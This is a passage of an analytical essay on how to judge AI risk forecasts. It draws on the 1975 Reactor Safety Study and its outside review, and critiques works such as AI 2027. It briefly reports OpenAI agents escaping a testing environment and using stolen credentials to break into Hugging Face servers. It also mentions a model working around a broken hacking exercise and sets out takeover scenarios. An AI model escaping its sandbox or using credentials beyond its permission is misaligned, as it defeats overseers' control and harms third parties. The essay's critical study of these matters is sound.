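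This is because the two groups mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes that also included large falls in population or wellbeing. The groups also tended to care about different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research into controlling AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually sought power.

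The exact figures don't mean much, since the study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. Participants were also guessing how they would react to news several years away, and Tetlock's research on experts suggests that people may not react as they expect. But their guesses are on record, so if METR reports such an AI in 2029 and a sceptic who said they would move to 3.4% stays at 1%, the sceptic should explain why.

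Opponents in other fields seem to change their views a little more, by their own account. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that an adversarial collaboration had changed their beliefs or their opponent's, and 24% said it had not. Another 41% gave answers classed as "complicated", such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

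### Marking your own predictions

A simpler way to invite checking is to publish predictions and grade them later. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research and business, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year. The next edition grades each one as a hit, partial or miss and explains why. The authors say they never edit the original wording. Of the 69 predictions they have graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

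The authors grade their own predictions, as the AI 2027 team has also done with its scenario, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the predictions they marked partly correct. The overall record is 48% if these partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count as hits. For the predictions made in 2025, with two hits, five partials and three misses, the same choices give 20%, 45% and 70%. An outside judge could settle the grading with little effort.

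It is harder to tell whether 48% is good. The predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The record is impressive if well-informed people would have given these events a 20% chance on average, but poor if they would have said 70%. The authors say that most of the events were unlikely, and they're right that anyone can get a high score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Readers can now vote on the nine predictions for the next twelve months, and votes cast before the outcomes are known could provide a comparison.

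The authors handle the timing excuse well. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and did not change the score, even after chips had become central to American export controls by 2022. They also published an analysis of where their predictions up to 2024 had failed. With half credit for partly correct predictions, they scored 75% on what the AI industry would do, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. A scorecard like this can show that forecasters are honest about their past predictions, but to show that they have learned from them, their next predictions about investment would have to be more cautious or rest on better evidence.

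### Triggers set in advance

People who plan around a forecast can also decide beforehand when to reconsider it. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, advise governments to set "reassessment triggers" tied to things they can observe. For example, officials who had assumed that advanced AI was a long way off would have to revise their plans if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research.

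These examples still need the details that make a forecast checkable. Does "several weeks" mean the time a human team would need, or the time the AI takes? Does a project count if an engineer steps in twice? AI companies have the best data on the share of research that is automated, and they may not want to publish it.

Both triggers would also move the forecast earlier. By the arithmetic above, if reaching a milestone by 2028 would bring the forecast forward, then missing it should push the forecast back, and an honest planner would write that down too. Sarma and colleagues do give a two-sided test elsewhere. If training runs costing $10 billion or more produce systems that handle unfamiliar problems well, this would support the view that current methods are enough to reach AGI, while stalled performance on such problems despite the spending would support the opposite view.

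They also warn against treating triggers as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once a system crosses them. This somewhat weakens the advice, since officials who are free to interpret a milestone afterwards can also dismiss it. A reasonable compromise is for the trigger to require a public review by a set date, in which officials either change the plan or explain why they haven't.

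### New evidence or a new definition?

In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues count this as a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. To judge such a change, a reader needs the old and new estimates for the same question and the evidence that came in between.

A forecaster can avoid admitting a mistake by redefining the prediction. Suppose a company's founder promises in 2024 that AI will do every office job by 2027, then announces success in 2027 because AI can help with every office job. Or a campaigner who predicted mass unemployment by 2027 might start counting everyone whose job has changed as unemployed. Neither has given a new probability or mentioned an error, and readers who hadn't kept the original wording might not notice the change. NASA's officials did something similar when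 they stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure.

Forecasters sometimes have good reasons to change a definition. A data source may close, or every AI system may score close to 100% on the benchmark a forecast relied on. The forecaster should then announce the change and, where possible, give estimates under both the old and new definitions, so readers can see how much of the difference from the earlier forecast comes from the new definition.

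Comparing answers to different questions can make a forecast revision look much larger than it was. Surveys of AI researchers, for example, give separate dates for every task and every occupation. The 2022 survey's date for every occupation was 2164, and the 2023 survey's date for every task was 2047. Someone comparing those two dates would conclude that researchers had brought their forecast forward by 117 years, although neither forecast had moved by more than 48 years.

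## How independent is the criticism, and does the speaker's interest matter?

Few readers compare a forecaster's new wording with the old, and even fewer check the calculations in a long technical report. They rely on critics to do both, so they need to know who the critics are and what they were free to examine. American nuclear regulators learned this in the 1970s from a study of reactor accidents that was partly risk analysis and partly promotion.

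### Reactors and meteors

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated nuclear power and promoted it. In 1957 it published a study of the worst accident it thought a reactor could have. The estimated damage was alarming, but the study had no realistic probability for such an accident. Some experts had refused to give one because doing so might encourage the belief that the probability could be estimated.

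When the AEC updated the study in 1965, the estimated damage rose because newer reactors were larger. A contractor then estimated the chance of such an accident at between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ a year. At the lower rate, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The AEC didn't trust these figures and never published the update, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the regulator. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the AEC, asked to see the update. The AEC refused but agreed to produce a new study.

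Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new work with Saul Levine of the AEC. It took about 60 people three years. Rasmussen had warned at the start that they might not have enough data for accurate results.

The team used event trees, like the one for the fuel depot described earlier, to follow what might happen after something broke. To find out how often each safeguard would fail, they used fault trees, which work backwards. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as emergency pumps that deliver no water, and traces the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two pumps and needs only one of them. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and both depend on a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000. The water stops if the power fails or if both pumps fail:

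0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0011

Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, so they could estimate the failure rate of a whole system that had never failed. But a fault tree includes only the causes that somebody thought of. An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply would estimate 0.0001, which is 11 times too low.

By the time the study came out in October 1975, Congress had abolished the AEC because its two roles conflicted, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, it put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year. The executive summary of NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave the same odds for a meteor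 hitting an American population centre and killing 1,000. It put the risk of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year for someone living near a reactor.

These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after the accident, as a footnote explained. A table later in the summary is less comforting. For accidents with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year, the study's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. Thirty years at that rate would mean about 5,000 cancers. The authors compared the 170 with the 17,000 cancers a year that the same population would have anyway, and concluded that nobody could detect the increase.

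### What the outside reviewers found

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall, whose committee had held hearings on the study, asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead set up a technical review by seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study "a conscientious and honest effort" and praised its use of fault trees and event trees. They couldn't tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated the uncertainty, though they couldn't say by how much.

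The summary's charts carried a note that the true probabilities were probably within a factor of five of the estimates. Lewis and colleagues thought the data were too limited to support that claim. They also thought the authors had dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and other events that can disable several safeguards at once, and had used some incorrect statistical methods.

Lewis and colleagues also found plain mistakes. Critics of the draft had worried that radioactive strontium could leak through groundwater into rivers. The study's staff replied that its concentration would stay well below the permitted level, even in a fairly small river. When Lewis and colleagues redid the calculation with the study's own numbers, they got ten times the permitted level. The staff had also defended fault trees by citing 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the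 real one, but those cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rates depended on a single part.

Lewis and colleagues objected most strongly to the executive summary, which they considered a poor description of the report, written in a soothing tone for the public. Several people had asked the staff to label the deaths in the charts "early fatalities", but the staff never responded. According to the summary, no judgement had been made on whether the risks were acceptable, but the reviewers thought the presentation suggested one.

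Lewis's group found too much confidence in the engineers' calculations, as well as fault with the summary. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis answered "No, that isn't quite right" when an interviewer suggested, more or less, that the engineers had done sound work and somebody else had spoiled it with a slanted summary.

The NRC accepted the criticism in January 1979. In a policy statement sent to Congress by its chairman, Hendrie (1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study and to attach it to future copies of the study. But it kept the method and encouraged its staff to use it wherever the data were good enough.

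Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a pump failed, a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident rescued the method. He thinks the method then became more useful because nobody needed it any longer to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

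The accident was also mild evidence that the study's estimate was too low. American reactors of this kind had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then, and at the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2%. Yet according to Bartel, Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important kind of accident and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Even if he is right, the authors did not have the evidence in 1975 to be as confident as they sounded.

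### What makes a review independent?

The study had many critics before Lewis. The AEC's regulatory staff commented at length on the draft in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), and government agencies, companies, environmental groups and others sent about 90 letters. But these critics had much less effect than the Lewis review did. One company told Lewis and colleagues that 34 of the 45 faults it had found in the draft remained in the final version.

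| | Comments on the draft, 1974–75 | Lewis review, 1977–78 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the critics? | Critics volunteered, and a large share of the qualified people worked for the reactor industry | The NRC paid, under pressure from Congress, and chose people with a wide range of views |
| What can they see? | A report so confusing that few could follow its calculations, with little time to try | The same report, plus a year of testimony and help from the NRC's staff |
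| Can they publish? | Yes, but the study's staff grouped the comments and summarized them in an appendix | Yes, in full |
| Do the authors have to answer? | The staff answered many comments but evaded or ignored some good ones | The NRC responded publicly to the main findings |

Who pays for a review is probably the least important of these. The NRC paid for a review that embarrassed it, and Open Philanthropy paid superforecasters who largely disagreed with Carlsmith's argument. Who chooses the reviewers matters more. The Lewis group included a scientist from the power industry's research institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who doubted, in a footnote, that the method could ever give much confidence that meltdowns were rare enough. Readers on either side of the nuclear debate could find someone in the group to trust.

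Even so, the group had ties to the NRC. Budnitz took a senior job there in August 1978, a month before the review came out. Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group, and its harsh findings make this easy to believe.

Outside reviewers need more than copies of the documents. The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and Lewis and colleagues found it hard to trace a calculation through it. Many of the outside reviews were finished only after the final version had appeared.

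The right to publish matters because a company could otherwise keep unfavorable reviews secret. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound analyses and 30% of flawed ones. If the reviewer will publish whatever the result, an approval is useful evidence, because it is three times as likely for a sound analysis as for a flawed one. Now suppose a company can commission five such reviews in private and release only the one it likes best. It will get at least one approval for almost every sound analysis, but also for 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the flawed ones, so the published approval is very weak evidence that the analysis is sound.

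If the authors don't have to answer a critic, they can publish the critic's comments and carry on as before. In a 1975 press release, the NRC boasted that its staff had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments.

### Who checks the AI companies?

Outsiders usually need an AI company's help to check its account of its own risks. For example, to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research, they mostly have to rely on reports from the companies' researchers. Sarma and colleagues point out that those researchers have reasons to emphasize AI's contribution. They suggest that companies share their internal records with regulators or a trusted group of evaluators. They also want independent experts to red-team the models behind influential AI forecasts, and forecasting organisations to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

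RAND's own report shows how hard it is to be completely independent. RAND discloses that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Those companies' products therefore helped write an assessment of forecasts about their own technology. RAND also publishes a list of its donors and says they have no influence over the findings. These disclosures don't show that the report is unbiased, but they help skeptical readers decide where to look for bias.

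In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR for an outside review, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

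This review met some of the conditions above, since METR is a nonprofit and published its findings. But OpenAI chose METR, and much of the evidence was presumably inside the company, so METR depended on OpenAI's staff to tell it what had happened and what records existed.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, says the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

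The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, but didn't explain further. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage its staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

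Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some information secret, such as details that would help someone repeat the attack. But outside reviewers often need employees to tell them which questions to ask. If employees think they might lose their jobs for saying too much to METR, they will say less, even if OpenAI was justified in these three cases. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing rules on what staff may tell an outside reviewer and letting someone outside the company hear disputes about those rules.

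The economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI earlier, in September 2025. In a farewell message quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), he complained that it was becoming harder to combine careful research with acting as an "informal promotional entity" for the company. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said that the company remains committed to long-term research and that applying research in the real world makes it more rigorous. Cunningham's remark is one employee's opinion, but the AEC had the same two jobs, and Congress eventually decided that one agency shouldn't do both.

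### Can AI systems do the reviewing?

The 1975 study suffered from a shortage of qualified people outside the industry, and AI safety has a similar problem. AI systems could help if they were good judges of safety research. One way to test this would be to show them pairs of research proposals and count how often they pick the one experts prefer.

Suppose an AI model agreed with the experts on 60 of 100 pairs. Someone guessing would do at least that well only about 3% of the time, so the model would seem to have some judgement. But if it was the best of ten models tested, the result would be much weaker evidence, because at least one of ten guessers would do as well about 25% of the time. A score of 60 would also look better if two experts agreed with each other on only 65 pairs than if they agreed on 90.

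Such a test would measure only agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and it wouldn't cover everything a reviewer does. AI systems may be much better at finding mistakes in work that has a right answer, such as the strontium calculation, than at judging which research is worth pursuing. For the moment, a company that had AI models review its safety plans would need people to check whether the models had identified the right problems, and it would have to explain who built the models.

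### Do warnings of disaster advertise the product?

The AEC and the NRC promoted reactors by playing down their dangers, but some critics think AI companies promote their products by exaggerating the dangers. Vice summarizes the suspicion as people who warn that a technology could ruin us often having something to sell. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated promises and turns them into fears.

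Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the charge in more detail for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that executives who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, including Elon Musk, did not pause. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules, and a few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken Europe's AI law.

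Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They want regulators to concentrate on wrongful arrests, surveillance and biased decisions about housing and health care. They also accuse AI companies of publishing research that nobody can reproduce, such as OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data. Outsiders could not test this claim because OpenAI would not let them see the data.

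This is a good objection to the evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim was false. Later AI systems have solved problems that no human had solved, so OpenAI may well have been right about GPT-4.

The evidence for a deliberate marketing strategy is fairly weak. Kayser-Bril describes the order of events but doesn't show that the warnings caused the change in the law, and he thinks a secret agreement between the companies is unlikely. Executives who kept building AI after calling for a pause may have been insincere, or they may have been willing to stop only if their rivals did too. Critics also disagree about whether the same testimony was alarmist. Hanna and Bender complain that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted at extinction when he told Congress in 2023 that AI could go "quite wrong", while Yudkowsky and Soares complain that he avoided the subject. He had written in 2015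 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he gave Congress a list of concerns such as privacy and disinformation.

If playing down a danger and stressing it both count as advertising, the charge that a company is advertising can't be proved wrong. A better test would be to compare what the company says in public with what it says in private, or to look for warnings that go against its interests. An executive who supports a strict law that would delay the company's own products is more believable than one who warns of extinction and offers voluntary rules.

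### When the speaker's interest matters

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. They argue that executives' motives don't affect how a very intelligent machine would behave, so anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to study AI. They add that people with no corporate incentives, themselves included, were giving these warnings years before the companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI would probably increase the danger. These earlier warnings show that the companies did not invent the concern, though Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the companies could still be using it to sell products.

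A speaker's motives don't affect whether an argument is correct. If a chemist calculates that a factory's cooling system is too small, the calculation is right or wrong whoever paid for it. But motives matter a lot when a speaker asks to be believed without giving reasons that others can check.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about 80% of dangerous technologies and 10% of safe ones, so a warning from this expert should raise the reader's estimate to 47%. A company that benefits from making its product sound powerful might warn about 80% of dangerous technologies and 60% of safe ones, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 13%. The company's motive removes most of the value of its warning, but the warning is still no reason to think the technology is safer than the reader first thought.

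Arguments and testimony are hard to separate in practice. One of Carlsmith's premises is that a safe AI system would be much harder to build than a dangerous one. Most people can't check this themselves, so they have to trust somebody's judgement even when they can read the argument. An author with a stake in the conclusion can also mislead readers without saying anything false. The reactor study's summary included an accurate note about early deaths, but readers who looked only at the charts would have missed thousands of possible cancers. Readers should ask for more evidence from authors who have a stake, and ask critics to look for what those authors left out.

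If readers ignored everyone with an interest, they would have few experts left. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and many researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI would lose funding if the risks turned out to be small. Hanna works at an institute that studies AI's present harms, and AlgorithmWatch campaigns against them, so both benefit when officials give those harms more attention. METR will probably need the AI companies' cooperation again, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

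The power industry had an obvious interest in the reactor study. Its research institute, EPRI, agreed with Lewis and colleagues about most of the study's faults but disagreed about its results. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study probably overstated the risk and, at worst, understated it by a factor of less than four. Readers had good reason to check that calculation, but if Budnitz is right about the frequencies, the estimate was not far wrong, and anyone who rejected it because of its source made a mistake.

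## How well does writing on AI risk carry the markers?

Almost everyone who writes about AI risk has a stake in the answer, so comparing authors fairly requires looking at how they make their claims. Four widely read works describe very different futures for AI.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon outgrow human control. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), called for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI might do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and he expected the American government to take charge of it soon afterwards. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied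 to this kind of forecast with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

| Marker | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | *Situational Awareness* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and conditions | Present, though not in the story itself | Partial: a condition, but no date or number | Partial: dates, but no odds for the main claim | Partial: two specific predictions, no numbers |
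| Mechanism | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Uncertainty | Present | Partial: about when and how, not whether | Partial | Partial |
| Updating rules | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial: a failure condition, added later |
| Red-teaming | Present, mostly after publication | Partial | Partial: outside scorecards | Partial |

These grades are judgements, and another careful reader might move several of them up or down one step. All four works state a mechanism, so that marker doesn't distinguish them.

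### A story with a model behind it

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, who wrote AI 2027 with four others, said they wrote it because people often claimed that AI could do various things, or even take over, without working through what that would look like. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems first speed up its programmers, then replace them, and then do its research. Each step makes the next come sooner. There are two endings, one in which people slow down in time and one in which they keep racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues described their goal as "predictive accuracy" and planned prizes for the best rival scenarios.

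The title of AI 2027 caused some confusion. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can still think that AGI will probably arrive after 2027. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the front page to prevent misunderstandings.

The date came partly from a separate model of when AI would outdo a company's best programmers. One version used METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon", the length of programming tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025. The authors gave substantial weight to a curve on which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

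In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a very long critique of this model. One objection needs only a little arithmetic. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, and the total is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years whatever its starting value. Even an AI that could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon by the same date. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's data, with predicted arrival times for the superhuman programmer ranging from less than a year away to never.

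*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agrees that many curves fit the data and admits several errors, but defends the accelerating curve. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to shoot upwards at some point. This is a fair reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% per doubling was the right rate.

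The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the faults they had found, along with a few smaller changes, moved this version's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman programmer by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team called corrections of this size normal in a young field, and they may be. But readers of the original could not have known that mistakes had shifted the median by more than two years.

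titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts worked well as red-teaming. titotal could see the code, published everything, and got a detailed public answer. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi praised titotal for sharing code and letting the authors check the critique first. It would have been even better if someone had checked the model this closely before almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website.

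### Grading the story

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened. They measured pace, so a change that took twelve months instead of the predicted six would score 50%. Overall, they estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

Some of the misses were large. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, admitted that it had circulated a faulty graph of time horizons. Progress had kept up with a typical run of the model but was only two thirds as fast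 as the graph showed.

In the scenario, AI takes over programming around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until about December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the date to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

The 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. Treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. To their credit, they chose the least flattering figure, but they chose it after seeing the results. If they had published a scoring rule in April 2025, readers would not have had to trust them.

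In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% for its calculations. It had also changed its method by dropping the mid-2025 test scores, which were well behind, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which were mostly on pace. Without redoing the calculation, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 65% comes from faster progress. The group counted its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 as a miss.

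The scenario's largest numerical error was about public attention. In the scenario, AI rose in a survey of what the public considers important, but the actual survey showed no change. The group wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The reader thought most of the public had ignored or dismissed the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The reply conceded that people who knew nothing else should trust the survey over the authors' impressions.

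### The dates moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's forecast date for AGI moved later during 2025, but his forecasts have since moved earlier. The easiest to follow is his forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, his median for this was late 2029. In April it was mid-2028, and in August it was November 2027.

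*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons for the first of these moves. METR had improved its tests, new models had done well on them, and time horizons seemed to be doubling roughly every four months, rather than the five and a half Kokotajlo had assumed. He also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, and outsiders can check it much less easily than the new test results.

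By August the group preferred another method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make the work 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

The formula gives May 2028. But METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The formula is clear, and it shows that the date depends heavily on a quantity nobody has measured well.

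Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a separate range for each author in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo was 90% sure that an automated coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same confidence level was October 2070. Those two dates tell a reader more than an average would. The group also announced that its forecasts would now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Its earlier documents had implied the opposite, and its members had not all been making the same assumption, so their earlier medians may not be quite comparable.

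Three months later they had to revise again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the speedup five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup from AI by November. All of them now expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027.

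They reported the under-4% figure themselves and looked for the fault in their model, though they found no clear answer. They had also moved their dates both earlier and later, which is a small point in their favour. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3, in which case AI's share would be only about 1.2 and the surprise would mostly disappear. The post's title, that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 after all, is also firmer than its contents, which give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They used the post to call for an urgent pause or slowdown, so it is both analysis and campaigning.

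### A condition without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares state their condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't predict when somebody will build one.

They describe a mechanism like Carlsmith's but give no percentages. Companies train AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, so nobody designs a system's goals or can read them afterwards. The system ends up with drives that match its makers' wishes only in situations like those in training. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar, which they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. A superintelligence with such drives would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would win any fight over them.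 Nobody would survive the first serious failure, so engineers could not learn from it the way NASA's engineers learned from the Challenger disaster.

The comparison with evolution is probably the easiest step to attack, because developers can test a system thousands of times and retrain it, while nothing in evolution examined brains or corrected them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a system too weak to escape give little information about one that could.

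In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend their near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone by separating easy predictions from hard ones. A novice who plays against a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, they admit they don't know when or how the catastrophe would happen, and they present their story about an escaped AI called Sable only as an illustration. But the chess prediction is supported by thousands of recorded games that programs have won against people, and there is no comparable record of how superintelligences behave.

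Soares sounded less certain when he put figures on separate steps. For Carlsmith's last five premises, which assume that dangerous systems are feasible, his quick estimates multiply to:

1.00 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.00 ≈ 0.81

This estimate is still extremely high, and Soares distrusted splitting the argument this way. The systems Carlsmith considered were also less capable than a superintelligence. Even so, a one in five chance of avoiding catastrophe is hard to reconcile with a title that rules out any chance.

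The weakest marker is updating. If the claim is true, a full test would kill everyone, so the authors needed to name earlier tests, with dates. They do cite odd behaviour by existing systems, such as an OpenAI model that worked around a broken hacking exercise, as a sign of what training produces. But they don't say how much several years of more capable systems without such behaviour would weaken their case. Their claim also depends on the methods used. If somebody built a superintelligence and people survived, they could answer that its makers had used better methods, unless the authors had listed beforehand which methods the claim covers.

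### Straight lines and an investment fund

Aschenbrenner gave more dates than Yudkowsky and Soares, and he got them mostly by extending trends. The computing power used to train leading AI systems was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had roughly the effect of another threefold increase. Together they amounted to about a tenfold increase each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. Another jump of that size by 2027, with improvements that turned chatbots into agents, might produce an AI able to do AI research.

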